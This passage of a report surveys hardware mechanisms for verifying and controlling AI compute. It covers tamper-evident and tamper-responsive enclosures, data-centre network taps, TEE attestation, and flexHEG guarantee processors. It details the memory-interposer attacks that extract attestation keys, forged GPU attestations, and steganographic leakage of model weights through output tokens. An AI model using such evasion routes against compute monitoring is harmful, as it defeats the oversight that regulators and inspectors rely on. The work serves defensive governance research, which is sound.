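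Governments have tried to do better with stronger enclosures. *Survey of High Security Tamper-indicating Enclosures* (Black, 1991) reviewed products meant to protect treaty equipment from an attacker with the resources of a national laboratory. Even these were designed only to detect a determined attack, not to prevent it. The survey is evidence of what the designers intended. A published attempt by such a laboratory to open an enclosure unnoticed would be stronger evidence. Smith and Weingart, who designed IBM's 4758, doubted that commercial seals could pass such a test.

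### The case for relying on evidence

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that protections on AI chips do not have to be tamper-proof to be useful. The standard should depend on the attacker:

| Attacker | Realistic attacks | What the protection should achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Companies avoiding licence costs or reporting | Altered firmware, disguised workloads, flaws in licence checks | Make evasion cost more than compliance |
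| Well-resourced groups in permissive countries | Side-channel attacks and fault injection on selected chips | Make evasion cost more than compliance |
| States with specialised chip laboratories | Editing circuits on the chip, or adding a backdoor during manufacture | Leave evidence that others can find later |

Ansari compares the standard for states to the IAEA's work. If a member of an agreement attacks its own chips, inspectors should be able to detect the attack by examining the chips, cutting samples open or spotting gaps in a chip register. Ansari also thinks a state could alter individual chips, but that altering thousands one by one would be economically implausible.

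That last claim is doubtful, since a state could afford the labour to open 20,000 chips at the rate Tarnovsky reached with Infineon's. But a large operation is also easier to detect. Suppose a state has altered a fraction *p* of its chips, and an examination reveals an alteration with probability *d*. If inspectors examine *k* chips at random from a large stock, the chance that they catch at least one is about

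1 − (1 − *pd*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

If the state has altered 10% of its chips and each examination of an altered chip detects the tampering half the time, inspecting 50 chips gives a 92% chance of discovery. The chance drops to 22% if poor seals cut the detection rate to 5%, or if the state has altered only 1% of its chips, with the other figure unchanged. Tamper evidence is therefore a good defence against widespread tampering when the seals are reasonably strong. It is much weaker for rules that a few altered chips can defeat, such as a limit on cluster size.

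In 2024 CNAS similarly proposed developing security in stages. Early versions could be useful with buyers who have little reason to attack them, while engineers work on hardware for more hostile settings. CNAS estimated, and Ansari repeats, that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the full mechanisms, which would then take another four years to spread widely enough. Waiting for hardware that can resist attacks by a state would leave chips without even modest protection during that time.

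The approach offers little protection against a backdoor added during design or manufacture, which Ansari sees as the most serious threat from states. A chip with such a backdoor arrives with its seals intact and matches every other chip from the same production run. Inspectors would need a trustworthy sample to compare it with, and might have to destroy many chips to find a small change.

### Access, timing and blame

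Evidence is useful only if inspectors can examine it. The IAEA works with the consent of its member states and, as Ansari notes, has no power to switch off a nuclear facility. Inspections are also labour-intensive and cannot be continuous. A government that refuses entry keeps its chips, and inspectors can no longer find out how it is using them. The refusal is a warning, but other governments must decide how to respond without knowing whether there was a violation.

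Inspectors also get the evidence only after the event. The IAEA's film cameras were built to cover three months between visits, which is long enough for a large training run. By the time inspectors find a broken seal, the owner may have copied the model to other computers. A tamper response that disables the chip can take effect before the owner gets any unauthorised work out of it, and does not require anyone's permission.

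Supporters of evidence can reply that most governments would rather not be caught. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, uses a simple condition from cryptography. Cheating does not pay when

probability of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain.

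An attacker who has to stay hidden fails if any one of several checks catches them. This makes defence much easier than against an opponent who can attack openly as often as they like. However, a government may be willing to be caught if it expects a decisive military advantage from a single training run, or expects other countries to do little about a violation.

It also matters whether inspectors can show that an anomaly was deliberate. Cankaya points out that a failed check might come from a cheating attempt, a random memory error or faulty software. If the parties excuse every anomaly, cheats can blame malfunctions, but if they treat every one as a violation, false alarms will soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya proposes that the parties test the system for common errors beforehand and agree on steps for investigating the rest, but does not specify those steps.

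### Network taps at the edge of the data centre

Inspectors who can monitor everything that leaves a site do not have to monitor every item in it. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles, the United States installed a monitored gate at a Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk. Sandia's system for such gates used scales and infrared beams to check whether a vehicle was large and heavy enough to carry a rocket motor. If so, the driver had to accept an inspection or turn back; other vehicles could leave.

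Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, apply a similar idea to the data entering and leaving an AI data centre. Their design does not require any accelerator to be sealed or to report honestly on itself. It works as follows:

1. All outside connections pass through a gateway containing network taps, which copy the traffic.
2. The gateway computes hashes of the contents. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes but does not reveal the data.
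3. It sends the hashes to the inspecting country and nothing else. The data centre's owner keeps the original data.
4. Later, the inspecting country picks some of the hashes and asks for the matching data.
5. The owner supplies the data to a secure facility, which checks whether the declared work really produced it. The inspectors see only the result.

An owner who invents a record afterwards cannot make it match the hashes. The gateway also has to stop the owner from hiding messages in ordinary traffic, for instance in unused packet fields or in the intervals between packets, so it overwrites those fields and releases packets on a fixed schedule.

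Some of those fields have to contain random numbers, and whoever chooses the numbers could use them to send a coded message, which is the problem Simmons found. In this design each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two, so neither controls the result.

Neither side has to trust the other's processors. When the inspecting country's processor sends out hashes, a passive splitter, essentially a piece of glass that divides a beam of light, gives the owner an identical copy. The owner computes the same hashes and compares them. The owner's equipment then retransmits the hashes to remove any signal hidden in their timing, and a second splitter lets the inspecting country check that nothing has changed. Both sides can examine the splitters much more easily than a modern chip.

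The taps do not stop a forbidden computation inside the data centre, but they make it hard to get the results out unnoticed. They also cannot detect computers that the owner never declared. The largest remaining leak is in the output of AI models, which can vary slightly even when an inspector repeats the same computation. An owner could use this variation to hide about 0.1 bits in each token, the small unit of text that a model produces. In a data centre with 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, this adds up to 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. That is a worst case, and making the computations exactly repeatable would nearly close the leak.

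Nobody has yet tested the complete design in hardware. The team's software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical connection at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits. Other researchers have built equipment that cleans traffic at that speed. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months, and they recommend that security specialists try to break it.

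### Guards in place of sealed chips

The MIRI draft builds the taps into a larger system. Cankaya led both projects, so the draft extends the earlier paper rather than independently supporting it. The draft adds a detailed plan for the secure facility where the parties check the data. At least three small computer clusters would repeat the work, one trusted by the owner, one by the inspecting country and one by a third party. They would release a result only if they all agreed.

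Each party could use a fast commercial AI chip for the heavy computation without trusting it. A much simpler device would give the chip the inputs but withhold the answer that the data centre's owner had claimed, so a compromised chip could not copy that answer.

In a draft, Cankaya advises researchers to give up on making advanced chips that two rival states can both trust. Cankaya writes that nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build mutually trusted electronics and have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. Cankaya considers seals useful as extra layers, along with PUFs, which identify a chip or material by its random manufacturing differences. But Cankaya thinks the problem of fully protecting chips against tampering by a highly capable state is "unlikely to be solved in the near future (if ever)".

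The system therefore depends on guarded sites. The parties would continuously monitor who enters the data centre and which devices they touch, along with the cables, the perimeter and any suspicious radio or sound signals. They would inspect the splitters and other simple parts at random. These safeguards would let them use accelerators that are already installed. Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to deploy. These figures are targets, since nobody has built the system, and Cankaya asks specialists to find mistakes in the draft.

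Guards and taps could suit two governments that have declared their large data centres and agreed to admit each other's inspectors. They don't protect against a buyer who has smuggled accelerators into an unlisted warehouse, because nobody guards the warehouse or taps its traffic. In that case, the only protection is whatever the manufacturer built into the hardware before it was sold.

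## Security hardware in today's AI servers and the attacks on it

AI accelerators hidden in a buyer's warehouse may still be able to prove their identity and check their own firmware. Chipmakers added these features to protect customers' data and models, mainly from hostile software. They rely on guards at the data centre to prevent most physical attacks. In 2025 researchers showed that someone with access to a server could defeat important parts of this protection with less than $1,000 of equipment.

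### What current accelerators contain

Nvidia's H100, announced in 2022, was the first GPU to support *confidential computing*, which runs software in a hardware-protected area that the machine's operator cannot read. Engineers call this area a *trusted execution environment* (TEE). Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, explains that a TEE separates three roles: a cloud company runs the chip, its manufacturer secures it, and the customer controls the data.

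The protection starts at the factory and continues each time the chip is used:

1. The manufacturer burns a unique secret key into tiny fuses on the chip. This key is the chip's identity.
2. When the chip starts, it checks the manufacturer's signature on its firmware and rejects anything unsigned.
3. The chip signs an attestation of the firmware it has loaded.
4. The customer checks the attestation and sends encrypted data, which the chip decrypts inside the protected area.

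Some devices also will not load old firmware. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, explain that such a device stores a minimum version number in secure memory, so its owner cannot go back to a version with a known flaw. They think a firmware update might make existing accelerators require periodic authorisation to keep running. But they describe the hardware security on these devices as "limited", and warn that fault injection can get unauthorised firmware past the signature check on chips that are not protected against such attacks.

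Nvidia has since extended encryption from single GPUs to a whole rack. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, the Vera Rubin NVL72, presented in January 2026, encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, including NVLink, the fast network joining the GPUs. VentureBeat reports that AMD's competing Helios rack prioritizes open standards. Google's AI chips, called TPUs, did not yet support confidential computing when elsiejang1 wrote the newsletter article *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. A regulator would therefore find these features on only some accelerators.

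Encrypted connections make it much harder to steal a model by tapping a cable, but they do not stop an owner from removing a GPU or working on its circuits. A chip also has to decrypt data before computing with it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI developers against the most capable states, identifies the compute cores and the accelerator's memory as places where unencrypted data needs protection from tampering.

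They also point out a weakness in Blackwell, the Nvidia generation before Rubin. A Blackwell GPU relies on a TEE in the server's CPU to isolate its memory and verify its code. The GPU's protection therefore depends partly on a chip that another company may have made.

Thiergart and colleagues warn of another gap in current accelerators, which cannot stop an attacker from combining individually authorised operations to extract secret data. Cambridge researchers found a similar flaw in the IBM 4758's banking software. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, addresses the accelerator gap by having the accelerator's firmware attest to the whole sequence of tasks. It also removes the need to trust the CPU.

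### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has already tried to control what buyers do with its GPUs. In early 2021 cryptocurrency miners were buying so many gaming cards that gamers struggled to find them. That February Nvidia released the GeForce RTX 3060 with a limiter that roughly halved the card's speed when it detected mining of Ethereum, then the most popular currency to mine on GPUs. The limiter relied on the driver, the chip and the card's firmware. Nvidia also offered miners separate cards without the limit.

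In March Nvidia accidentally released a driver that switched the limiter off. It withdrew the driver, but people who had downloaded a copy could keep using it. Nvidia put limiters on more models from May. Developers then updated mining programs to recover part of the lost speed, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that recovered all of it. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, and Nvidia removed the limit the following month.

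Tamper response would not have protected the limiter, because miners did not have to open any chips. The limiter had to detect forbidden work by how it behaved, so programmers could keep changing their software until it was no longer detected. A licence that counts all work avoids this problem because it does not need to distinguish one kind from another. But an accident like Nvidia's would be just as damaging to a licensing system, unless the chips could be made to reject the faulty version afterwards.

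### Three attacks on server memory

An AI accelerator usually works alongside a CPU, which keeps much of its data in memory modules plugged into the server's main board. Anyone who can open the server can reach the connection between the CPU and these modules. CPUs with confidential computing therefore encrypt the data before sending it to memory. Intel's SGX protects a single program this way, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect an entire virtual machine, a simulated computer that a customer rents.

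In autumn 2025 researchers published three attacks that use an *interposer*, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and its slot.

| Attack | Systems attacked | Cost of equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Access to protected memory, which they could read or corrupt |
| WireTap | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Up to about $1,000 | An SGX attestation key |
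| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |

DDR5 is the newer of the two memory types and the one that current servers use.

Researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM. KU Leuven says the attacker needs only limited access to the server's main board. Intel and AMD had issued software updates to fix BadRAM, an earlier attack by the same team, but Battering RAM exploited a remaining hardware weakness. The researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that the interposer can be made malicious "with just a flip of a switch", so a server checked before then could appear to be working normally.

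WireTap came from Georgia Tech and Purdue University. Kaspersky's *Hacking TEEs in server infrastructure* notes that the two teams worked independently and published within days of each other, which suggests the weakness was not especially hard to find once researchers examined the memory connection. Keysight's *DRAM Interposer Attacks on Confidential Computing* (2025) puts the cost of the interposers at $50 to $1,000.

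In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended the WireTap work to current servers, testing Intel's fifth-generation Xeon processors and AMD's Zen 5. They spent less than $1,000 on equipment for watching a server's memory, which they built from second-hand parts using tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. Cost estimates for attacks on AI hardware therefore deserve some caution, since later teams may pay far less than the first to succeed.

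According to Schneier, the attack takes about three minutes and requires control of the server's operating system. This requirement is a real obstacle for an intruder in someone else's data centre, but not for an owner who wants to break a rule on AI chips, because the owner already controls the operating system.

The underlying weakness was a compromise chipmakers made for speed and scale. Chuang and colleagues explain that earlier Intel chips for PCs had stronger memory encryption but could protect only 512 MB. To protect up to 1 TB in servers, Intel adopted a method that always produces the same encrypted text when the same data is written to the same memory location. The new design also dropped checks for altered or replayed data. Intel has indicated that it cannot fix this on existing processors with an update, so Chuang and colleagues expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable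 future.

### A valid attestation for an unprotected machine

Chuang and colleagues extracted Intel keys from machines that Intel's system rated as fully trusted and up to date. With such a key, they could sign a false report that a program was running inside a TEE. They could do this for any processor, not just the one they had opened.

They then tested the effect on GPUs with dstack, a software kit for running applications in TEEs. They presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. Two applications, including a chat interface for a language model, passed Nvidia's attestation check while running with no TEE protection.

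Chuang and colleagues did this without breaking into the GPU or extracting its key. The Nvidia attestation was genuine but described another machine. A verifier relies on the CPU's report to link the GPU to the software and computer around it, and that report was false. The attack is a practical example of the danger O'Gara and colleagues described for location checks, where a key in one place is used to attest to hardware in another.

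For compute governance, the attack mostly threatens rules that depend on reports. An owner could no longer give a regulator convincing evidence of which software had run, because a dishonest owner could forge the same evidence. A licence check inside the GPU would be less exposed, since forging a CPU's report does not make the GPU skip the check. Rubin racks use Nvidia's own Vera CPUs, which none of the three teams attacked.

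One extracted key can support very many false reports with almost no extra effort. As with copied pay-television cards, a verifier can limit the damage by detecting when one identity is used for too many machines. An owner would then need to open more servers, but each takes three minutes, compared with the hours Tarnovsky needed for each Infineon chip.

### What the makers exclude

Neither Intel nor AMD promised a fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 as affected, and repeats that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation, for the same reason. Thiergart and colleagues report that the security claims for commercial AI accelerators also exclude physical attacks.

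Schneier objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against", since a TEE is meant to protect customers from the company that runs the machine. The makers intend TEEs more narrowly, to protect customers from malicious software and remote administrators, and rely on the cloud company's guards to keep people away from the hardware. This can be sensible if the customer trusts the cloud company to control its own buildings. Chuang and colleagues found that many blockchain projects had ignored that condition and let anyone, anywhere, join with a machine that passed attestation.

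After TEE.fail, according to Chuang and colleagues, some of those projects began checking where a processor is. They accept it only if it appears to be in a secure cloud facility or is on a list of individual processors known to be in safe places. Security then depends again on the guards at the facility. The check would help an AI developer who rents accelerators from a reputable cloud company, but it gives a regulator little assurance if the regulator suspects the company running the data centre of cheating.

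### AMD's protection for the back of a chip

The strongest commercial move towards physical protection comes from a different part of the chip market. AMD sells *FPGAs*, chips whose circuits a customer can reconfigure after manufacture, and larger "adaptive" chips that combine such circuits with ordinary processors. Defence companies buy many of them for equipment that an enemy may capture.

Manufacturers mount many modern chips upside down, with the wiring facing the circuit board and the bare back of the silicon facing up. This often lets an attacker read or disturb the circuits through the back, for example with a laser. *BackMon*, a paper by Mosavirik and Tajik, proposes detecting such attacks through changes in the chip's electrical properties. When they wrote it, they knew of few countermeasures in the research literature and none on the market.

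Researchers have repeatedly recovered secret configuration data through the back of AMD's older 7-Series FPGAs. AMD treated these attacks as outside the security it had promised, both in *Optical Probing of Readback CRC Bus* (2026) and in *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port (ICAP)*. In the latter, it advised customers at higher risk of physical attack to consider tamper-evident or tamper-responsive enclosures.

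In November 2026 AMD announced chips with built-in protection against physical attacks. Its press release, which TechPowerUp reproduced as *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, describes Versal TR (for "tamper-resistant"), a new version of its Versal AI Edge Series Gen 2. AMD covers the back of the main chip completely with a second piece of silicon containing sensors that detect physical attacks. The two pieces are bonded together, and the chip will not boot if someone has removed or tampered with the protective layer. AMD has also added a second detector for the brief voltage disturbances that attackers use for fault injection.

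Refusing to boot is close to what compute governance needs, because the attacker loses the use of the processor as well as its secrets. The sensor layer and the processor also depend on each other, as Kömmerling and Kuhn recommended for smartcards in 1999. AMD did not say in its announcement how well the bond would resist a laboratory that could practise on hundreds of chips, or whether the sensors react when the chip has no power. The startup check would at least detect a missing layer at the next boot.

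AMD expects to ship the first samples of its tamper-resistant Versal chips in the second half of 2027 and start production in the first half of 2028. Sugue (2026), in *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security*, reports that AMD is aiming them at defence, critical infrastructure, financial technology and data-centre networking. The largest version performs up to 369 trillion simple operations a second, compared with about 50,000 trillion for a Rubin GPU, though the Rubin figure is for less precise numbers.

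Moving the design to a large accelerator would be difficult because a data-centre GPU loses most of its heat through its back, where a protective layer would sit between the silicon and the cooler. An edge chip produces far less heat, so Versal TR does not prove that the method would work on a Rubin GPU.

Some of AMD's Versal chips already have a tamper response. *PLM Secure Lockdown Flow* describes how firmware clears the parts of the device in turn after a reported tamper event, if the customer has selected that response. A defence company would choose it, but the owner of an accelerator with a licence check would prefer to leave it off, so a regulator would need the manufacturer to enable it permanently. The sequence also relies on the chip's processors still running correctly, a dependence that IBM deliberately avoided in the 4758.

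AMD has addressed the memory problem in another product line, its Versal Premium Gen 2 chips. At the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, it listed tapped memory connections and swapped accelerator cards among the threats these chips should withstand. ServeTheHome's *AMD Versal Premium Gen2 at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that the chips can put memory inside the processor package and use encryption with counters to block replayed data. AMD can therefore defend against attacks that it treats as out of scope for its server CPUs, at least on smaller chips for customers who will pay for the protection.

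### Protecting the building as well

Thiergart and colleagues want AI developers to require physical protection when they buy accelerators. SL5, or Security Level 5, is a term from a 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation, for security that could plausibly stop a top-priority operation by one of the world's most capable states. Under the standard, such an operation might employ the equivalent of 1,000 experts for years and spend up to $1 billion, a million times what TEE.fail cost.

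Several clauses deal with tampering. Purchase contracts should require tamper protection, which should cover every place where secret data is unencrypted, including the compute cores. Chipmakers should also guard against tampering during design and manufacture. Buyers should test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery and inspect critical hardware for changes, for instance with X-rays.

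The draft is less definite about what a chip should do when it detects an attack. It leaves the mechanisms to each organisation's threat assessment and states only that a response "may include" zeroization. Its suggested tests for new accelerators cover memory isolation, attestation and the rejection of unsigned firmware, but not attempts to open the chip. In its current form, the draft indicates that some customers may want tamper response but gives chipmakers no specification to build to.

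The standard relies on the building for much of its physical security. Rooms with access to protected models would have no windows, and people would enter through pairs of interlocking doors. Two authorised people would have to be present at all times. Depending on how the secrets are stored, guards would have to respond to an alarm within five or fifteen minutes. Even a five-minute response might be too slow to stop someone from fitting an interposer, but the guards could still catch the intruder and take the server out of use.

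The standard also limits how fast data can leave the area that holds the model, using hardware that software cannot override. A thief who got past every other control would still need an impractically long time to send out the whole model.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a more specialised facility for running trained models. The facility would combine strict separation between parts of the system, data diodes (devices that let data travel in only one direction) and mathematical proofs that critical components follow their design. RAND says developers could build one now with proven technology. It accepts that fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access would make the facility unsuitable for most uses, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

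Both proposals protect an AI developer from thieves, spies and its own disloyal employees. The guards work for the developer, so they would not stop it from opening its own servers. The SL5 requirements could still help governance indirectly. If AI developers demand tamper protection for their own models, chipmakers will have a commercial reason to develop it, and regulators could later ask for a version that the owner cannot turn off.

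### The distance from tamper response

A tamper response needs a detector, power to keep the detector running, and a reaction that finishes before the attacker can stop it. IBM put all three into a small card in 1997. The table compares that card with current AI servers and AMD's upcoming chips.

| Part | IBM 4758 | Current AI accelerators and servers | AMD Versal TR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | A mesh around the whole card | No sensor layer that makers publicly describe | Sensors across the back of the chip |
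| Power when unplugged | A battery | No battery for tamper sensors that makers publicly describe | Not stated, but a startup check finds a damaged or missing layer |
| Reaction | Erase the keys and stop the processor | No publicly described reaction to someone opening the hardware | Refuse to boot |

Even the server as a whole lacks reliable tamper detection. Many ordinary servers have a switch that records when someone opens the lid, like the switches in the old Visa security module. But the record goes to the owner, who also has to open the lid for routine repairs. The three memory attacks succeeded using hardware placed inside the server, and none of the processors detected the intrusion. An attacker can also unplug an interposer afterwards, so a later inspection might find nothing.

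An owner can disconnect an accelerator from power before working on it, which would disable any tamper sensors, just as a smartcard's sensors stop working when the card is outside its reader. A battery would solve this, but somebody would have to maintain it on every unit. The alternative is to check for tampering at the next startup, which works only if opening the chip leaves a change that the attacker cannot repair.

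Existing accelerators also store their identity as a key burned into fuses, which makes it hard to erase. The key remains without power, unlike the keys in IBM's battery-backed memory. To destroy it, the chip would have to burn more fuses during the attack, which takes electricity.

How much tamper protection a regulator needs depends on the promise it wants to enforce. Petrie and Aarne argue that tamper evidence is enough to check what a chip has already done, as long as the owner cannot secretly tamper with many devices. To enforce a promise about future use, they think the hardware should permanently disable the accelerator before an attacker can get around the check.

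New security hardware would take years to reach most of the world's AI computing power. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding it to all the leading accelerator designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers start. Because of this delay, Petrie and Aarne also consider enclosures that someone could fit around accelerators after manufacture.

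## Proposed tamper-responsive enclosures for AI accelerators

The most detailed public design for such an enclosure is part of a proposal called *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or flexHEG. David "davidad" Dalrymple devised the original concept, and in April 2025 Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and Dalrymple set out a broader version in three reports commissioned by ARIA, a British research funding agency. A flexHEG device has two main parts. A *guarantee processor* beside the accelerator checks whether the accelerator's work follows the rules, and a *secure enclosure* around both stops the owner from altering either.

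Dalrymple imagined a device that would enforce an internationally agreed set of rules by itself. The device would have bug-free software and be impossible to tamper with, so no authority would need to know where it was or who owned it. Petrie and colleagues concluded that early versions could not meet this standard. Nobody could justify that much confidence in the physical protection until the devices had been widely used, so inspectors would have to examine some of them. Inspections require a register of owners and locations, which removes some of the privacy the original idea promised.

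### The guarantee processor

A single accelerator reveals little about the project it is working on, because almost any AI workload looks like a long series of matrix multiplications. The guarantee processors therefore have to follow data as it moves between accelerators. To check a limit on training compute, they would work roughly as follows:

1. Each processor counts the operations its accelerator performs on a piece of work.
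2. It attaches a signed receipt with this count to the result and passes both to the next device.
3. The next processor adds its own count, taking care not to count any work twice.
4. At the end, a processor signs a statement that the finished model took fewer than the permitted number of operations.

Outsiders see only the last statement. The same processor could also enforce a rule, for example by refusing to continue a training run that has passed the limit.

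Petrie and Aarne favour placing the guarantee processor on the path that data and instructions take into the accelerator, which they call an *interlock*. The processor can then treat the accelerator as a black box, without relying on what the accelerator reports about itself. The processor's position also determines how fast it must be, because an H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes a second with its own memory, 900 gigabytes a second with neighbouring GPUs, and 128 gigabytes a second over the connection that leads to the wider network.

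Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising place for outside developers to start. Data centre operators can already replace the card with another company's model, and modern cards can encrypt traffic. But GPUs in the same rack mostly communicate over NVLink, which bypasses the network card. To see what those GPUs are computing, the processor would have to read the accelerator's memory through another connection, and they warn that a sophisticated owner may be able to falsify what it reads there. They suggest that the processor recompute a random sample of the work to check it. Ideally the processor would have about 1/192 of the computing power of a Blackwell GPU, enough to repeat the work of one of the GPU's 192 main computing units.

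A guarantee processor would be safer inside the chip than on the circuit board, because an attacker would find signals inside the chip much harder to change. Nvidia reportedly puts 10 to 40 small general-purpose processors on each GPU, and new firmware might turn some of them into guarantee processors. However, their design is proprietary, so a foreign government would struggle to check them for backdoors. A separate processor could have a published design, which governments could compare with scans of randomly chosen chips. Petrie and Aarne also suggest using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and following the majority, although a third manufacturer would be another party that might try to sabotage the accelerator.

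Petrie and colleagues keep the tamper sensors and response in a self-contained system that the guarantee processor would not control, so that nobody can trigger the response remotely. Without this separation, anyone who took over the guarantee processors might be able to destroy a whole data centre's accelerators over the network. The owner could still face a temporary shutdown, because the guarantee processor could block an accelerator that has missed a required update, perhaps one due every three months.

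### Constant monitoring or a key in the wall

Petrie and Aarne describe two main ways for an enclosure to detect a break-in. One is *active sensing*, which IBM used in the 4758, where a circuit continuously monitors conductors in the wall. They put the reaction time at around a millisecond. Several sensors should be able to trigger the response independently, so that an attacker cannot stop it by disabling one.

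The battery has to keep the sensors running in transit too. IBM's security modules typically travel by priority shipping, in insulated boxes with gel packs, to avoid false triggers. One HP module used ten batteries.

The other method builds a *physically unclonable function*, or PUF, into the wall. A PUF turns small, random manufacturing differences into a secret key. The enclosure does not store the key while the power is off. A circuit inside recreates it at each startup by measuring the wall, so damaging the wall also damages the key. This needs no battery, but producing the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks on a running machine. The key also then has to pass through ordinary wires and memory. Petrie and Aarne would therefore arrange the enclosure so that nobody can reach those parts without first destroying the PUF, and add active sensing where a fast reaction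 is needed.

### A battery-free cover

In *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (2019), Immler, Obermaier and colleagues built and tested a cover that combines the two methods. They had earlier made a battery-free envelope using a custom manufacturing process, but they made the cover from ordinary flexible circuit board, which many factories can produce. The cover measured 14 by 14 cm and contained a fine mesh of conductors.

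At the factory, a circuit under the cover measures the capacitance (ability to hold electric charge) between the conductors in the cover's mesh and derives a key from the differences. It encrypts the device's sensitive data and discards the key, keeping only information that helps correct small measurement errors. At each startup, it checks for broken or joined conductors, measures the capacitance again, recreates the key and decrypts the data. It keeps checking the mesh while the device is running.

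The correction has to be generous enough to tolerate a warm day but not a drilled hole. The cover yields 128 values in a grid of 8 by 16. By a cautious estimate, each contributes 3.46 bits of unpredictability to the key. A hole 0.3 mm wide cuts at least one conductor in each direction and spoils a full row and a full column, or

8 + 16 − 1 = 23 values.

That destroys about 23 × 3.46 ≈ 80 bits of the key, leaving an attacker with roughly 2<sup>80</sup> possibilities to try. Temperature changes typically spoiled no more than three to five values, so the circuit could correct those errors without also correcting the damage from a hole.

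Immler and colleagues measured 115 covers to check that their keys differed enough from one another, and drilled holes in several. The 0.3 mm holes broke conductors, which the startup check alone would have detected, so the researchers had to switch that check off to study the effect on the key. They also tested three covers from −20 to +60 °C, and the remaining drift was small enough to correct.

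The results were weaker when the researchers repaired the damage. After their best repair, only eight values were still wrong, few enough that an attacker who also obtained the other measurements could use a computer to guess the missing part of the key. A second type of measurement would still have revealed the hole. The researchers concluded that the cover would detect attacks without repairs with very high probability, but that resisting skilled repairs would require better materials. They aimed for security comparable to FIPS 140-2 Level 3, one level below that of the IBM cards.

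The cover is good evidence that an enclosure can work without a battery. It is weaker evidence about accelerators, because the researchers designed it for security modules and tested only the top half of the enclosure, without a chip drawing a kilowatt underneath. Immler later helped write the workshop report by O'Gara and colleagues, which in 2025 still listed robust protection against well-resourced attackers as an open challenge.

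### Listening to a server with radio

A mesh has to wrap closely around what it protects, which is difficult for a whole server. In *Anti-Tamper Radio*, Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021) tried filling the case with radio waves instead. One antenna sends a signal and another receives it after it bounces around the metal case. Opening the lid, moving a cable or inserting a probe changes the reflections.

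The system records the strength of the signal at 500 frequencies when the server is known to be intact, and later compares new measurements with this record. If the strength at one frequency was *a* and is now *b*, the difference is

*d* = 1 − 2*ab* / (*a*<sup>2</sup> + *b*<sup>2</sup>).

The measure *d* is 0 if the signal has not changed and 0.2 if it has doubled or halved. The system averages *d* over the frequencies and raises an alarm if the average passes a threshold. Before use, it spends a short period learning which frequencies vary during normal operation, and it ignores the 30% that vary most.

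Staat and colleagues had a robot insert metal needles through holes in the lid. In an empty metal box, the system detected needles 0.1 mm thick once they were at least 16 mm deep. A harder test used 1 mm needles inserted 40 mm deep into a working server over ten days, with its fans running and its processors alternating between idle and full load.

| Equipment in the ten-day test | Needle positions detected, out of 117 | False alarms |
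|---|---|---|
| Laboratory instrument | 114 to 116 | None |
| Radio chips costing less than $5 each | 90 to 108 | None |

These figures are for a threshold that the researchers set high enough to avoid any false alarm during the test. The 117 positions covered only the part of the server that the antennas reached well. Other parts were in a radio shadow and would have needed more antennas, and the system is less sensitive close to the walls of any case. With the laboratory instrument, it measured about four times a second, which is slower than the millisecond sensing that Petrie and Aarne have in mind.

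All the needles were metal, which disturbs radio waves strongly. Staat and colleagues suggest that plastic tools might be harder to detect and recommend that independent attackers test a finished design. The method also needs a battery, because a monitoring system that has lost power cannot rule out tampering while it was off.

Its main advantage for AI servers is that technicians could open the case for a repair and then take a new reference measurement, whereas a mesh enclosure has to be thrown away once opened. But anything the technicians had added while the case was open would become part of the new reference. A regulator would need someone it trusts to be present, or at least to authorise the new measurement.

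Staat and colleagues note that an attacker gains nothing by jamming the radio, because this would only trigger the alarm. That holds for a thief who wants the keys, but if the alarm permanently disabled an accelerator, designers would also have to consider attackers who might jam the radio to damage the hardware. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) later combined the method with a surface whose reflections can be changed electronically.

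### How much to put inside

Petrie and Aarne compare enclosures of several sizes. The largest is a whole data centre, where security would depend on the walls and guards.

| What the enclosure contains | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
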